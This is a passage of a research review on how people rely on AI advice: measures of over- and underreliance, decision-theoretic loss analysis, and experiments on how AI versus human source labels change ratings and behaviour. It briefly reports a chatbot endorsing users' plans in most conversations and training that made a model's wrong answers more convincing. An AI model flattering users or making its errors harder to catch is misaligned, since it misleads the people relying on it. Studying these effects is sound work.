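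Whether participants resisted the classifier's advice too much depends on its accuracy. It was normally right 86 percent of the time, but the researchers selected reviews so that it was right on half. Participants' accuracy went from 55.5 percent alone to 53.9 percent with advice. They would have scored about 65 percent if the classifier had kept its usual accuracy, its errors had been independent of theirs, and they had switched answers at the same rates. At that accuracy, following its advice every time would have given them 86 percent.

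Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, applied similar measures to GPT-4o's advice on difficult logic questions from the American law-school admission test. People who saw the ordinary advice switched to it 66 percent of the time when it was right and 56 percent of the time when it was wrong. They followed advice much more often than the people judging hotel reviews, and the 10-point gap between their two rates shows they were slightly better at telling right advice from wrong. Bo and colleagues also counted a switch from one wrong answer to another as overreliance, although such a switch doesn't lower accuracy.

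Participants would have scored higher by following the advice more often, even though they followed 56 percent of the wrong advice, which is usually read as serious overreliance. The questions had five options, and participants got only 36.0 percent right alone. With advice, they got 46.1 percent right, averaged over all the groups, including three that received modified advice meant to make people more careful. Half the advice was deliberately wrong, so copying it every time would have scored 50 percent. Participants would have scored 62.1 percent if they had picked the right answer whenever either they or the model had it.

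When people estimate a quantity, whether they seem to rely on advice too much or too little also depends on how far they have to move towards it before the researcher counts it as reliance. Bo and colleagues had people guess the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar and then showed them GPT-4o's estimate. When the researchers counted any movement towards the advice, people relied on helpful advice 91 percent of the time and resisted unhelpful advice only 15 percent of the time, which looks like heavy overreliance. When the researchers counted only near-complete adoption, the figures for the same guesses were 47 and 68 percent, which looks more like underreliance. Raees and Papangelis found little research on whether measures of appropriate reliance are valid across different kinds of task.

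### Following too often, or on the wrong questions

Another puzzle led Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) to a different approach in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed the advice more. Yet when researchers count the mistakes, most come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should have followed it less.

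To resolve this, Guo and colleagues separate how often people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it. They treat each decision as a choice between the person's first answer and the AI's, and compare real people with an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information but can't see the future. The comparison uses four scores:

- The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or never following it.
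- The benchmark is what the ideal decision-maker would score by choosing case by case.
- The constrained benchmark is what the ideal decision-maker would score if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real people did.
- The last is what the real people scored.

The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, or the points lost by following advice too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the real score, or the points lost by following advice on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the distance from baseline to benchmark so that results from different tasks are comparable.

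Suppose a person and a model disagree on 100 two-option questions. Sixty need calculation, and the model is right on 90 percent of them. Forty need local knowledge, and the model is right on 40 percent of those. Someone who always follows the model gets 70 questions right. The ideal decision-maker follows it only on the calculation questions and gets 78 right. A real person follows it on 80 percent of each kind and gets 62 right.

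This person follows the model on 80 questions when the ideal number is 60, so by Guo and colleagues' definition they overrely. But an ideal decision-maker who had to follow it on 80 questions would score 74. Of the 16 points lost, 4 are reliance loss and 12 are discrimination loss. A warning to trust the model less could easily backfire, because if the person followed it on only 60 questions but still didn't distinguish between questions, their score would fall from 62 to 54.

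Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data when they reanalyzed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the AI's explanations had failed to help because they led people to rely on it too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on.

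They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people again judged hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from considering their answers as well as the AI's. Participants could do little better than follow the AI every time, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people can improve on it.

The framework leaves no room for a compromise between two estimates. Its benchmark is also hard to calculate when every question is different, because the choices of an ideal decision-maker fitted to the same data can reflect which answers turned out right. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more cautious version and reached the same conclusions. Both systems gave simpler advice than a chatbot does, but the diagnosis fits the results for GPT-4o, where people followed right advice only slightly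 more often than wrong advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) also trace both overreliance and underreliance to people's difficulty in telling correct AI advice from incorrect.

### Do planted errors exaggerate the problem?

An obvious objection to many of these experiments is that they contain far more errors than people meet in practice. The advice was wrong about half the time in the studies by Shaw and Nave, Schemmer and colleagues, and Bo and colleagues, while Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions on which the AI would fail. People used to chatbots that are usually right bring their habit of trusting them, which then looks foolish in an experiment designed to include so many errors. Bo and colleagues warn against treating their results as a realistic measure of how well people do with GPT-4o.

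The objection is valid for overall accuracy, so Study 1 doesn't show that people with chatbots would normally solve 51 percent of such puzzles. It is weaker against the follow rates, because researchers need plenty of wrong answers to measure them. If the chatbot had been right 95 percent of the time, the 238 people in Study 1 who had access to it would have read fewer than 50 wrong answers in total. Planting errors is a fair way to learn how people respond to a wrong answer, as long as the planted errors resemble real ones and people's responses don't depend much on how common wrong answers are.

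Defenders of the experiments can also reply that real errors, though rarer, tend to occur where users are least able to catch them. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. Raters judged whether models' answers were correct, with and without seeing the models' reasons. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a rater can't do well by accepting everything. Across seven models and five sets of maths and factual questions, raters tended to score lowest when judging the most accurate models, mainly because those models' reasons for wrong answers made the errors harder to spot.

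Training may be part of the cause. For one small model, Zhu and colleagues looked at wrong answers to school maths problems that raters had failed to spot when they saw the answer alone. When raters also read the model's reasons, they caught 72 percent of these errors at one stage of training, but 60 percent after further training on examples of preferred responses. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this further training made the wrong answers more fluent.

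The raters in these comparisons were other language models, so the evidence about people is indirect. In one check, 19 undergraduates judged 83.6 percent of answers to competition maths problems correctly without the reasons and 80.9 percent with them. This fits the idea that reasons don't help people much, but the group is small and the test did not compare stronger models with weaker ones.

Even if a model's errors cluster, people don't necessarily overrely on it. A model might answer 95 percent of 1,000 questions correctly, making 9 mistakes on 900 routine questions and 41 on 100 unusual ones. A user who would get 75 of the unusual questions right alone would gain 16 correct answers by ignoring the model on those, provided they can recognise which questions are unusual. A user who would get only 40 right should follow the model there too. That user will accept 41 wrong answers, some of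 which may do real harm, but had no better option.

So clustering produces overreliance only where the user or another available source would do better than the model. The car-buying experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues is an example, because the model made the error by itself and ordinary search was a better source that was available. But nothing in the answer showed that this question differed from the previous four, on which the model had served people well.

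Quick checks would help, because a user who can check an answer doesn't have to guess where the errors are. Fok and Weld argue that an AI's explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. A path drawn through a maze lets people do this because tracing it is faster than solving the maze, but a list of the factors behind a prediction that someone will reoffend doesn't, because nobody can check the prediction until later.

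*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes this. An explanation can also help without proving the answer, if its features tend to go with the model being right or wrong. An unusually vague explanation, for example, could in principle warn people that the answer may be wrong. But people don't seem to pick up such signals reliably. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), they overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations as without.

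### How better models change the verdict

As models improve, the right weight to give their advice rises. In the example with estimates, where the person's error was 30, the best weight is 0.5 for an advisor with the same error, 0.9 for one with an error of 10 and 0.99 for one with an error of 3. A person who always moves halfway toward the advice would give it the right weight at first, but far too little as the advisor improved.

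A model can improve enough to change whether people should rely on it. Zhu and colleagues found that training after the initial stage raised one small model's accuracy on school maths by as much as 56 percentage points. In the table for Study 1, a gain that large would move a chatbot from the first row, where people would be better off without it, to beyond the third, where they should use it more. Today's strongest models rarely fail on puzzles like the bat and ball, so the bottom rows are the realistic ones for them.

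Overriding a model also becomes riskier as the model improves. In Study 1, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 20.2 percent of its wrong answers and 7.3 percent of its right ones. The chatbot was right half the time, so about 73 percent of the answers they rejected were wrong. If it had been right 95 percent of the time and they had rejected answers at the same rates, only about 13 percent of the rejected answers would have been wrong. For overriding to remain worthwhile at that accuracy, people would have to be far better at telling wrong answers from right ones than they were in the study.

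A model's average accuracy can still mislead a particular user. People may bring harder questions to a better model, so the share of wrong answers they receive may fall more slowly than test scores suggest. A model that is right 95 percent of the time overall may also be right much less often in the user's own area of expertise. To decide whether to follow the model's advice in that area, the user needs to know how accurate both they and the model are in it.

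## Do people rate the same advice lower when told an AI wrote it?

The experiments with faulty chatbots show people trusting advice too much. The best evidence of people trusting it too little comes from experiments in which everyone reads the same advice with a randomly assigned source label, which says who wrote it. If people who see "AI" reliably rate the advice lower than people who see "doctor", the label must be the cause.

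Researchers keep the text constant because AI and human advice usually differ in more than who wrote them. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, asked 1,455 members of an American hospital system's patient panel to rate replies to patients' messages. The AI-drafted replies tended to be longer and more detailed, and people rated them 0.30 points higher on a five-point satisfaction scale. But people were 0.13 points less satisfied with either kind of reply when the label said an AI wrote it than when the label said their clinician did.

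### Medical advice from a doctor or a chatbot

Reis and colleagues ran two experiments, one with 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities and one with 1,230 people who matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone read four short exchanges in which a member of the public asked an online health platform about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted the answers, and a physician had edited them and checked their accuracy. A third of the participants saw the answers labelled "human", a third "AI" and a third "human + AI", so only the last group saw an accurate label.

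The researchers report the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. In the first study, answers labeled as a physician's scored higher than those labeled as an AI's by 0.28 on reliability and 0.27 on empathy, which are small effects. If one reader were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the physician label would give the higher reliability rating about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if labels didn't matter.

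In the second study, the gaps in reliability and empathy ratings were at least 0.21. Readers also said they were less willing to follow the advice when the label mentioned AI, by at least 0.31. In both studies, the label made no difference to how easy people found the answers to understand, so readers did not rate the AI lower on everything.

In the second study, Reis and colleagues excluded 137 people who could not correctly name the source of the advice at the end, so the results describe people who noticed and remembered the label. Outside an experiment, a small notice above an answer might have less effect because fewer people would read it.

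### Why a doctor's review did not help

Reis and colleagues found that answers labeled "human + AI", meaning a doctor had checked the AI's answer, scored no better than answers labeled "AI". In the first study, they scored 0.29 lower than answers labeled "human" on reliability and 0.26 lower on empathy.

The wording may be part of the reason. In the second study, the combined source was an AI-supported chatbot whose answers a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented, which makes the doctor sound like a checker rather than the author. Cavalier and colleagues asked patients to rank five ways of disclosing that AI had helped with a message. The most popular, which 33 percent put first, said the doctor had written the message with the support of automated tools. The ranking doesn't show whether that wording would remove the penalty.

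Another possibility is that using AI makes the doctor look worse. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician's competence at 3.85 on average when nothing mentioned AI, 3.71 when the physician used AI for administration, and 3.58 when the physician used it for treatment. They also saw physicians who used AI as less trustworthy and less empathic. Since administrative work has little to do with the quality of a diagnosis, but using AI for it still lowered the ratings, people seem to be reacting to more than the risk of a medical error.

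Reis and colleagues suggest that people may find AI dehumanising or doubt that it considers their individual circumstances. They also cite an earlier study in which people trusted a combination of human and AI more when assured that humans would make the final decision. The label in their own study gave no such assurance, so people might have trusted the advice more if the label had given a doctor clearer authority over the answer.

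### Answers from an unknown source

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found signs of both too much trust and too little. They had GPT-3, a language model older than ChatGPT, answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public's medical questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"), and the researchers classed 56 percent of the answers as high-accuracy and 44 percent as low-accuracy. In three experiments with about 100 people each, every participant then read ten answers drawn from a mix of doctors' and AI answers.

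In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50 to 53 percent of the time, close to chance, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. In the second, people rated the answers without any information about the source.

| Average rating, source hidden | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings calling the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
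| Trustworthiness (out of 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Tendency to follow the advice (out of 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Readers rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. They found the high-accuracy AI answers more valid and trustworthy than the doctors', but their tendency to follow the advice did not differ reliably among the three kinds of answer. People who can't tell good medical answers from poor ones and are inclined to follow both will sometimes follow bad advice.

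The comparison with doctors is less alarming than it sounds. The doctors' answers were forum replies averaging 47 words, and readers found them harder to understand than the AI's. The "low accuracy" class also included answers that weren't necessarily wrong, such as those with three votes of "maybe" and one of "yes". The physicians may also have put some AI answers in that class partly because they knew an AI had written them. Three of the four physicians who sorted the AI answers also rated the doctors' answers, knowing which were which, and they gave the AI lower marks for accuracy. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source, found no reliable difference.

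The third experiment randomly labeled the answers as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels had little effect on most ratings, but people found high-accuracy AI answers more trustworthy with the "doctor" label than with either of the others. This is a sign of undertrust, because people trusted good answers less when the label correctly named an AI. As in the study by Reis and colleagues, mentioning a doctor alongside the AI didn't help.

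The "doctor" label did not reliably increase trust in low-accuracy answers. Shekar and colleagues infer that trust rises only when the source is trusted and the answer is accurate. But only about 33 people saw each label, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect on trust in the low-accuracy answers.

AI labels could also worsen both overtrust and undertrust. The Debrief's *AI-generated content* describes an experiment in which 433 people rated the credibility of health and science posts, some of them labeled as AI-generated. The label made accurate posts seem less credible and often made false ones seem more credible.

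### Nurses and online workers

People still prefer human advice to advice from newer AI systems. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) surveyed 1,502 American adults in July 2025. Participants read fictional conversations about eating eggs with high cholesterol, going to hospital with chest discomfort, and freezing eggs to preserve fertility. The study randomly labeled the advice as coming from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

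For the questions about cholesterol and chest discomfort, people rated the credibility of the advice at 3.53 out of 5 when it came from the human nurse, 3.13 from the AI nurse and 3.21 from ChatGPT. They also agreed more strongly that the patient should take the human nurse's advice, with an agreement score of 3.36 out of 4, compared with 3.20 for the AI nurse and 3.22 for ChatGPT. Presenting the AI as a medical specialist did not make people trust it more than a general chatbot. Still, people rated the credibility of both AIs' advice above 3, which meant "moderately credible".

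The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Some participants read advice that matched common expectations, such as cutting saturated fat to lower cholesterol. Others read advice that was accurate but surprising, such as eating full-fat dairy products and fewer carbohydrates. The expected advice scored 3.46 for credibility and the surprising advice 3.12. This gap did not depend reliably on the source, so people rated accurate advice lower when it was surprising, even when they thought a nurse had given it. Landrum told Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, that the study did not test whether people can tell right medical advice from wrong.

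The preference for a nurse might reflect her qualifications rather than her being human. Osborne and Bailey (2025), in *Me vs. the machine?*, instead compared ChatGPT with an ordinary online worker. They showed people the same dating advice, written by ChatGPT but attributed to one or the other. People rated it lower when it was attributed to ChatGPT, by 0.45 standard deviations on effectiveness, 0.30 on quality and 0.59 on authenticity. They were also less inclined to recommend following it. Qualifications can't explain these gaps, though people may especially want dating advice to come from another person.

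When Osborne and Bailey didn't say who wrote the advice, people rated ChatGPT's advice higher than advice written by online workers, by 1.04 points on quality and 0.39 on authenticity. Labeling it as ChatGPT's lowered its ratings by 0.34 points on quality, much less than its lead, and by 0.76 on authenticity, more than its lead. Whether a label cancels out the advantage of better advice can therefore depend on what people are rating.

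### Financial advice in three styles

Even without a label, readers may react to the way an AI writes. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) separated style from source. The researchers wrote advice on eight money problems in the neutral, analytical style of an AI assistant, the structured style of a financial planner and the chatty style of an online forum. They kept the facts, figures, recommendations and core reasoning the same. Some of the 285 American participants saw correct labels, some saw swapped labels and some saw none.

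Without labels, people rated the planner's style above the AI's on eight of ten measures. The largest gap, 0.60 standard deviations, was in how well the advice fitted the person's situation. Style alone can therefore produce what looks like a bias against AI. But the researchers wrote the advice to represent each style, so real chatbots may do better or worse. In the medical and dating studies, readers preferred the text that an AI had actually written.

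Labels had a smaller effect. When advice in the AI's style was falsely labeled as coming from a planner or a forum, its ratings for fit and overall quality were each 0.42 higher than with no label. Correct labels also raised ratings of fit, by 0.40, so the improvement in fit may come from having any label. Only the improvement in quality suggests a benefit from hiding the AI.

### A penalty for AI or a bonus for humans?

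Reis and colleagues, Landrum and colleagues, and Osborne and Bailey compared an AI label with a human one. None of these comparisons can show whether the AI label lowered ratings or the human label raised them. To find out, researchers need a group that sees the same text without a label. The gap then splits into two parts:

human rating − AI rating = (human rating − unlabelled rating) + (unlabelled rating − AI rating)

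The gap between ratings of human-labeled and AI-labeled advice can include a bonus for the human label and a penalty for the AI label. Suppose the same advice scores 5.5 with a human label and 5.1 with an AI label. If it scores 5.1 with no label, the whole gap is a human bonus, and telling readers that an AI wrote it doesn't lower its rating. If it scores 5.5 with no label, the whole gap is an AI penalty.

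Zhang and Gosline (2023) argue in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* that people rate a text higher when they know a human helped produce it. ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and professional writers at a consulting firm wrote adverts for five products and messages for five campaigns, such as one encouraging recycling. Another 1,203 people then rated the texts. One group was told nothing about whether humans or AI were involved, and another was told how each text had been produced. Unlike most label experiments, this one used only true labels.

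Without labels, people were more satisfied with ChatGPT's texts than with the professionals', rating them 5.29 and 4.93 out of 7. Learning that a human expert had written the professionals' texts raised satisfaction with them by 0.09 points and the amount people would pay for them by about 20 percent. Learning that ChatGPT had written its texts lowered satisfaction by 0.05 points and the amount people would pay by about 1 percent, but neither change was reliably different from zero. Even with the labels, people rated ChatGPT's work at least as highly as the professionals'.

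The evidence that the AI label did no harm is weaker than the evidence that the human label helped. The −0.05 estimate is uncertain enough that the true penalty could be larger than the 0.09 bonus. In one comparison, ChatGPT's campaign messages were less persuasive with the AI label, scoring 4.88 out of 7 instead of 5.07. People may also judge an advert for an air fryer differently from health advice, which could make them ill if it's wrong.

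Studies closer to advice point the other way. Cavalier and colleagues compared replies labelled as AI or human with replies that had no stated author. People were slightly less satisfied (by 0.09 points) with replies labelled as AI than with unlabelled ones, while the human label made no reliable difference. The share of people satisfied was 78 percent with the AI label, 81 percent with no label and 82 percent with the human label.

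In the first study of *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* (Böhm, Jörling and colleagues, 2023), 1,003 Americans read advice from a human expert or ChatGPT on problems such as global warming and fake news. Telling people who wrote the advice had no meaningful effect on how they rated it. Naming the AI did lower its competence rating, from 5.35 to 4.95 out of 7, while naming the human expert did not reliably change the expert's rating. The label described the AI as "knowledgeable", which may have softened the effect.

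| Study | What people rated | Human label compared with none | AI label compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Gosline | adverts and campaign messages | higher | mostly no reliable change |
| Cavalier and colleagues | replies to patients | no reliable change | lower |
| Böhm and colleagues | competence of the author | no reliable change | lower |
| Kapadia and colleagues | AI-style financial advice | higher on fit and quality | higher on fit |

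In Kapadia and colleagues' row, "human label" means a false label naming a planner or a forum. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about public policy with an AI label, a human-expert label or no label. The labels didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was, although 92 percent of those who saw a label believed the label.

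The effect of an AI label can depend on the reader's attitude to AI. *Know Your Author* (2026) found that labels had little average effect on ratings of short stories. But readers with negative attitudes to AI were less willing to recommend stories labelled as AI-written, while those with positive attitudes penalised them little or not at all.

### What people assume when there is no label

Researchers need an unlabelled group to separate a bonus for human authorship from a penalty for AI authorship, but this group is not neutral, because its readers may guess who wrote the text. Suppose readers rate advice at 6 when they think a human wrote it and at 5 when they think an AI did. If 90 percent of unlabelled readers assume a human author, their average will be 5.9, which gives an AI penalty of 0.9 and a human bonus of 0.1. If 90 percent assume an AI author, the average will be 5.1, which gives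 a penalty of 0.1 and a bonus of 0.9, even though readers' opinions of human and AI advice have not changed.

Cavalier and colleagues suggest that their patients assumed a human author unless told otherwise, which would explain why the human label added nothing. *The Disclosure Dilemma*, an experiment with 1,500 people, found that readers of public health messages did not suspect AI when nobody disclosed it. Böhm and colleagues asked readers who saw no label to guess the author on a scale from 1 ("definitely a human") to 7 ("definitely an AI"). The average guess was about 3.3, whether a human or an AI had written the text. Because these readers already leaned slightly towards a human, comparing human-labelled with unlabelled text probably understates any boost from believing a human wrote it.

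*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that, among 2,610 participants, a basic notice that a system was an AI changed none of their ratings of the system compared with no notice. This is plausibly because they already took it for an AI. As people come to expect AI-written text, more experiments may find that a human label raises ratings, and fewer that an AI label lowers them, even if nobody's opinion of AI changes. Researchers can check for this by showing readers the text without a label and asking who they think wrote it.

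### Judging someone else's problem

Most of these participants were not seeking advice. Reis and colleagues, Landrum and colleagues, and Kapadia and colleagues asked people to judge advice given to someone else. Shekar and colleagues asked people to imagine being the patient. Cavalier and colleagues used made-up messages, although most of their participants were real patients. Osborne and Bailey gave participants the dating problem.

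Böhm and colleagues came closest to testing how people rate advice on their own problems. In one study, 501 participants chose the goal that mattered most to them, such as saving money or exercising more, and then read ChatGPT's advice on it. Telling them that the advice came from an AI lowered the AI's competence rating from 5.67 to 5.24, but again had no meaningful effect on ratings of the advice. It also didn't reliably change people's intention to follow the advice, though the study could not rule out a small change. Personal relevance could matter in either direction, since people know more about their own circumstances but also have more to lose.

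### Is a lower rating a mistake?

If readers rate the same advice lower when it is labeled as AI-written, they may be trusting the AI version too little or the human version too much. In the study by Reis and colleagues, a physician had checked that the answers were accurate, so readers who trusted them less because of the AI label were probably trusting them too little.

Those readers may have been sensible to mark the answers down, though, given what they knew. People without medical training can't easily check an answer about reflux disease, so they have to use its source as evidence. Someone who believes that doctors are right more often than chatbots should trust a doctor's answer more, even if the two answers are identical. Whether that belief is reasonable depends on the model. It was reasonable for GPT-3, since physicians had doubted many of its answers, but Reis and colleagues cite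 research in which GPT-4 already diagnosed about as accurately as physicians.

This defence works less well for the "human + AI" label. Readers who saw that label knew a doctor had been involved, and those in the second study knew the doctor had revised the chatbot's answers. They had little reason to trust these answers less than a doctor's own, unless they thought the doctor had only skimmed them or that a doctor would have written better ones from scratch.

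## Does knowing the source change what people do?

People often rate advice lower when they learn that an AI wrote it, but they may still follow it. Reis and colleagues found that readers also said they were less willing to follow it, whereas Böhm and colleagues found that readers thought less of the author but not of the advice. Both teams recorded what people said. In experiments that record paid choices, revised answers or changes of belief, an AI label sometimes raises reliance, sometimes lowers it and often makes no measurable difference.

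### Paid choices and exam questions

Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, had people make decisions for money in a game that involved other players. Merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to rely on it too much. They followed it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment, which often harmed their own results and sometimes other people's. In the ratings experiments, by contrast, an AI label mostly made people rate advice lower.

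According to Voorter (2026), *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* found that participants in a game followed ChatGPT more often than human advisors and preferred its advice even to an expert's. Voorter, a psychology student in the Netherlands, tried a simplified version of the game with 71 people, nearly all aged 18 to 24. They saw a summary of an opponent's last three moves and a recommendation attributed to either ChatGPT or another participant, and they followed the two about equally often. The sample was smaller than the 104 people Voorter had calculated were needed, so this is only weak evidence against the original result.

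An AI label also made no clear difference in an experiment with exam questions. Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, gave 118 students at the University of California, Berkeley, multiple-choice questions from 25 subjects, with cash prizes for doing well. The students divided their confidence among four options, saw an answer from GPT-3.5, and then revised their confidence. Zhang labeled the advisor an "AI chatbot" for some students and an "expert" for others. To adapt the weight of advice to this format, Zhang measured the share of a student's remaining doubt that the advice removed. A student who went from 40 to 70 percent confidence in the advised option had closed 30 of the 60 points to certainty, a weight of 0.5.

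When the advisor gave no reasons, people gave the chatbot's advice an average weight of about 0.33 and the expert's about 0.30. But the data are compatible with the expert getting anything from about 0.14 less weight than the chatbot to 0.09 more, so a fairly large effect could have gone undetected.

The students also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could judge the advisor by its record instead of its label. For every 10-point rise in the accuracy suggested by that record, the weight they gave the advice rose by about 6 points for the chatbot and 5 for the expert. Zhang calculated that the students still gave the advice less than half the weight they should have, and would have scored better by trusting it more.

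### ChatGPT, fellow students and linguists

Fu and Hanaki (2024, last revised 2026) found a much larger difference between sources in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*. Students at Osaka University read 30 news articles and estimated what percentage of each had been written by a human rather than by GPT-2, an early language model. After each estimate, they saw one from GPT-4 or another student and could change their own. Their pay depended on accuracy.

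In sessions held in 2023 and 2024, students gave ChatGPT's estimates an average weight of 0.592, well above the 0.48 that Bailey and colleagues found for advisors who sounded especially good. Students gave other students' estimates an average weight of 0.326, close to Bailey and colleagues' 0.37 for advisors with a neutral description.

ChatGPT's estimates were about as accurate as the other students', so accuracy doesn't justify the gap. Both were wrong by about 28 percentage points on average, and the students' own first estimates were wrong by about 29. If people should move halfway toward the advice of an equally accurate advisor, the students gave ChatGPT a little too much weight and each other too little, and the second mistake was bigger. Students who received ChatGPT's advice also improved more. Their average error fell from 29.7 to 26.6 points, compared with 28.7 to 27.3 for those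 who received advice from other students.

Fu and Hanaki ran more sessions in 2025, adding estimates from academics who specialised in linguistics. Students gave the linguists' estimates a weight of 0.551, ChatGPT's 0.505 and earlier students' 0.322. The difference between the linguists and ChatGPT is small but statistically reliable. The linguists' estimates were slightly less accurate than ChatGPT's, possibly because the linguists weren't paid for accuracy, but the students had no way of knowing that ChatGPT's were better.

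Participants in the first sessions gave ChatGPT's advice more weight than participants in 2025 gave the linguists' advice, so comparing across years reverses the ranking found within 2025. Fu and Hanaki suggest that beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI-written text changed in the meantime. The comparison within 2025 is fairer because everyone followed the same procedure in the same year.

The experiment did not isolate the effect of the label, because each source supplied its own estimates, and two advisors with the same average error can still give different advice on a particular article. But the students' beliefs about the source clearly mattered, because they gave more weight to advice from whichever kind of source, AI or human, they thought would do better at the task.

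### Policy arguments and conspiracy theories

Labels might matter less when advice comes with an argument, because readers can judge the argument for themselves. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos and colleagues measured people's support for a policy, such as paying college athletes or importing medicines, on a 100-point scale before and after they read a message in favour of it. The researchers chose issues on which few people had firm views, so that the messages could shift opinions and the labels could affect the size of the shift.

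The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The increase was 1.04 points smaller with an AI label than with a human-expert label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by only 0.11 points, with an uncertainty range from a 1.7-point loss to a 2.0-point gain. The AI label is therefore unlikely to have reduced the persuasive effect by more than about a fifth.

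Two results hinted at a penalty for the AI label. Among people who believed the label they saw, the message labeled as AI was 1.82 points less persuasive than the one labeled as human, a difference just short of statistical significance. Older participants also responded less to messages labeled as AI than to those labeled as human.

Conspiracy theories are a harder test because people hold them more firmly. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against it over two rounds of conversation. Some of the 955 participants knew they were talking to an AI, and others thought they were talking to "an expert".

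Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5, and the drops did not differ reliably between labels. In the "expert" group, 45 percent of people later described the expert in words that showed they thought it was human, and 21 percent suspected an AI. Excluding the people who suspected an AI did not change the result.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same procedure and got a different result. The researchers recruited people with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 argue against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist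 or a trainee social worker. The researchers had expected the AI label to work better because they thought people would feel less judged by a machine. Instead, people saw the AI as less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom to decide.

Part of this gap may arise because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of those who got the human label. If doubters are also harder to persuade, excluding them makes the human label look more effective. The exclusions probably don't explain the whole gap. Even if none of the 87 had changed their minds, the average loss would have been close to 9 points with the human label, compared with 7 with the AI label, though the remaining difference could then be due to chance.

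In both studies, what the chatbot said mattered more than its label. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, varied one feature of such conversations at a time, including the length of the replies and whether there was a conversation at all. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument. People who can see the evidence have less reason to rely on who wrote it. That would also help explain why the source mattered so much in Fu and Hanaki's experiment, where the advice was just a number. But Zhang's results don't support this idea, because the label made no reliable difference with or without reasons.

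### A more trustworthy advisor, but the same donation

People can trust one advisor far more than another and still make the same decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a £97 lottery, asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won, and promised to carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, some participants discussed it in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some got no advice.

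People rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy than the human advisor, by 0.92 standard deviations. In the first study by Reis and colleagues, people rated advice labelled as AI less reliable than advice labelled as a doctor's, but that gap was less than a third as large. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The evidence for "no difference" over "some difference" was about five to one for the chatbot against the human advisor, but only about two to one for the chatbot against no advice.

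The chatbot wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with about 65 for the human advisors, and gave more facts and reasons. Its higher ratings therefore don't show that people trust advice more when they know an AI wrote it. Only 64 percent of those who talked to a person believed it was a person, although the main results were the same among those who believed this.

The advice itself helps explain why the donations hardly differed. When advisors suggested an amount, the chatbot's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human advisors' £35.90. The chatbot gave all £97 to charity each of the 20 times it was asked directly how to split the money, but in conversation it moved towards what the user wanted. It endorsed the user's plan in 87 percent of chats, compared with 47 percent for human advisors, and such agreement gives users no reason to change their plan, however much they trust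 the advisor.

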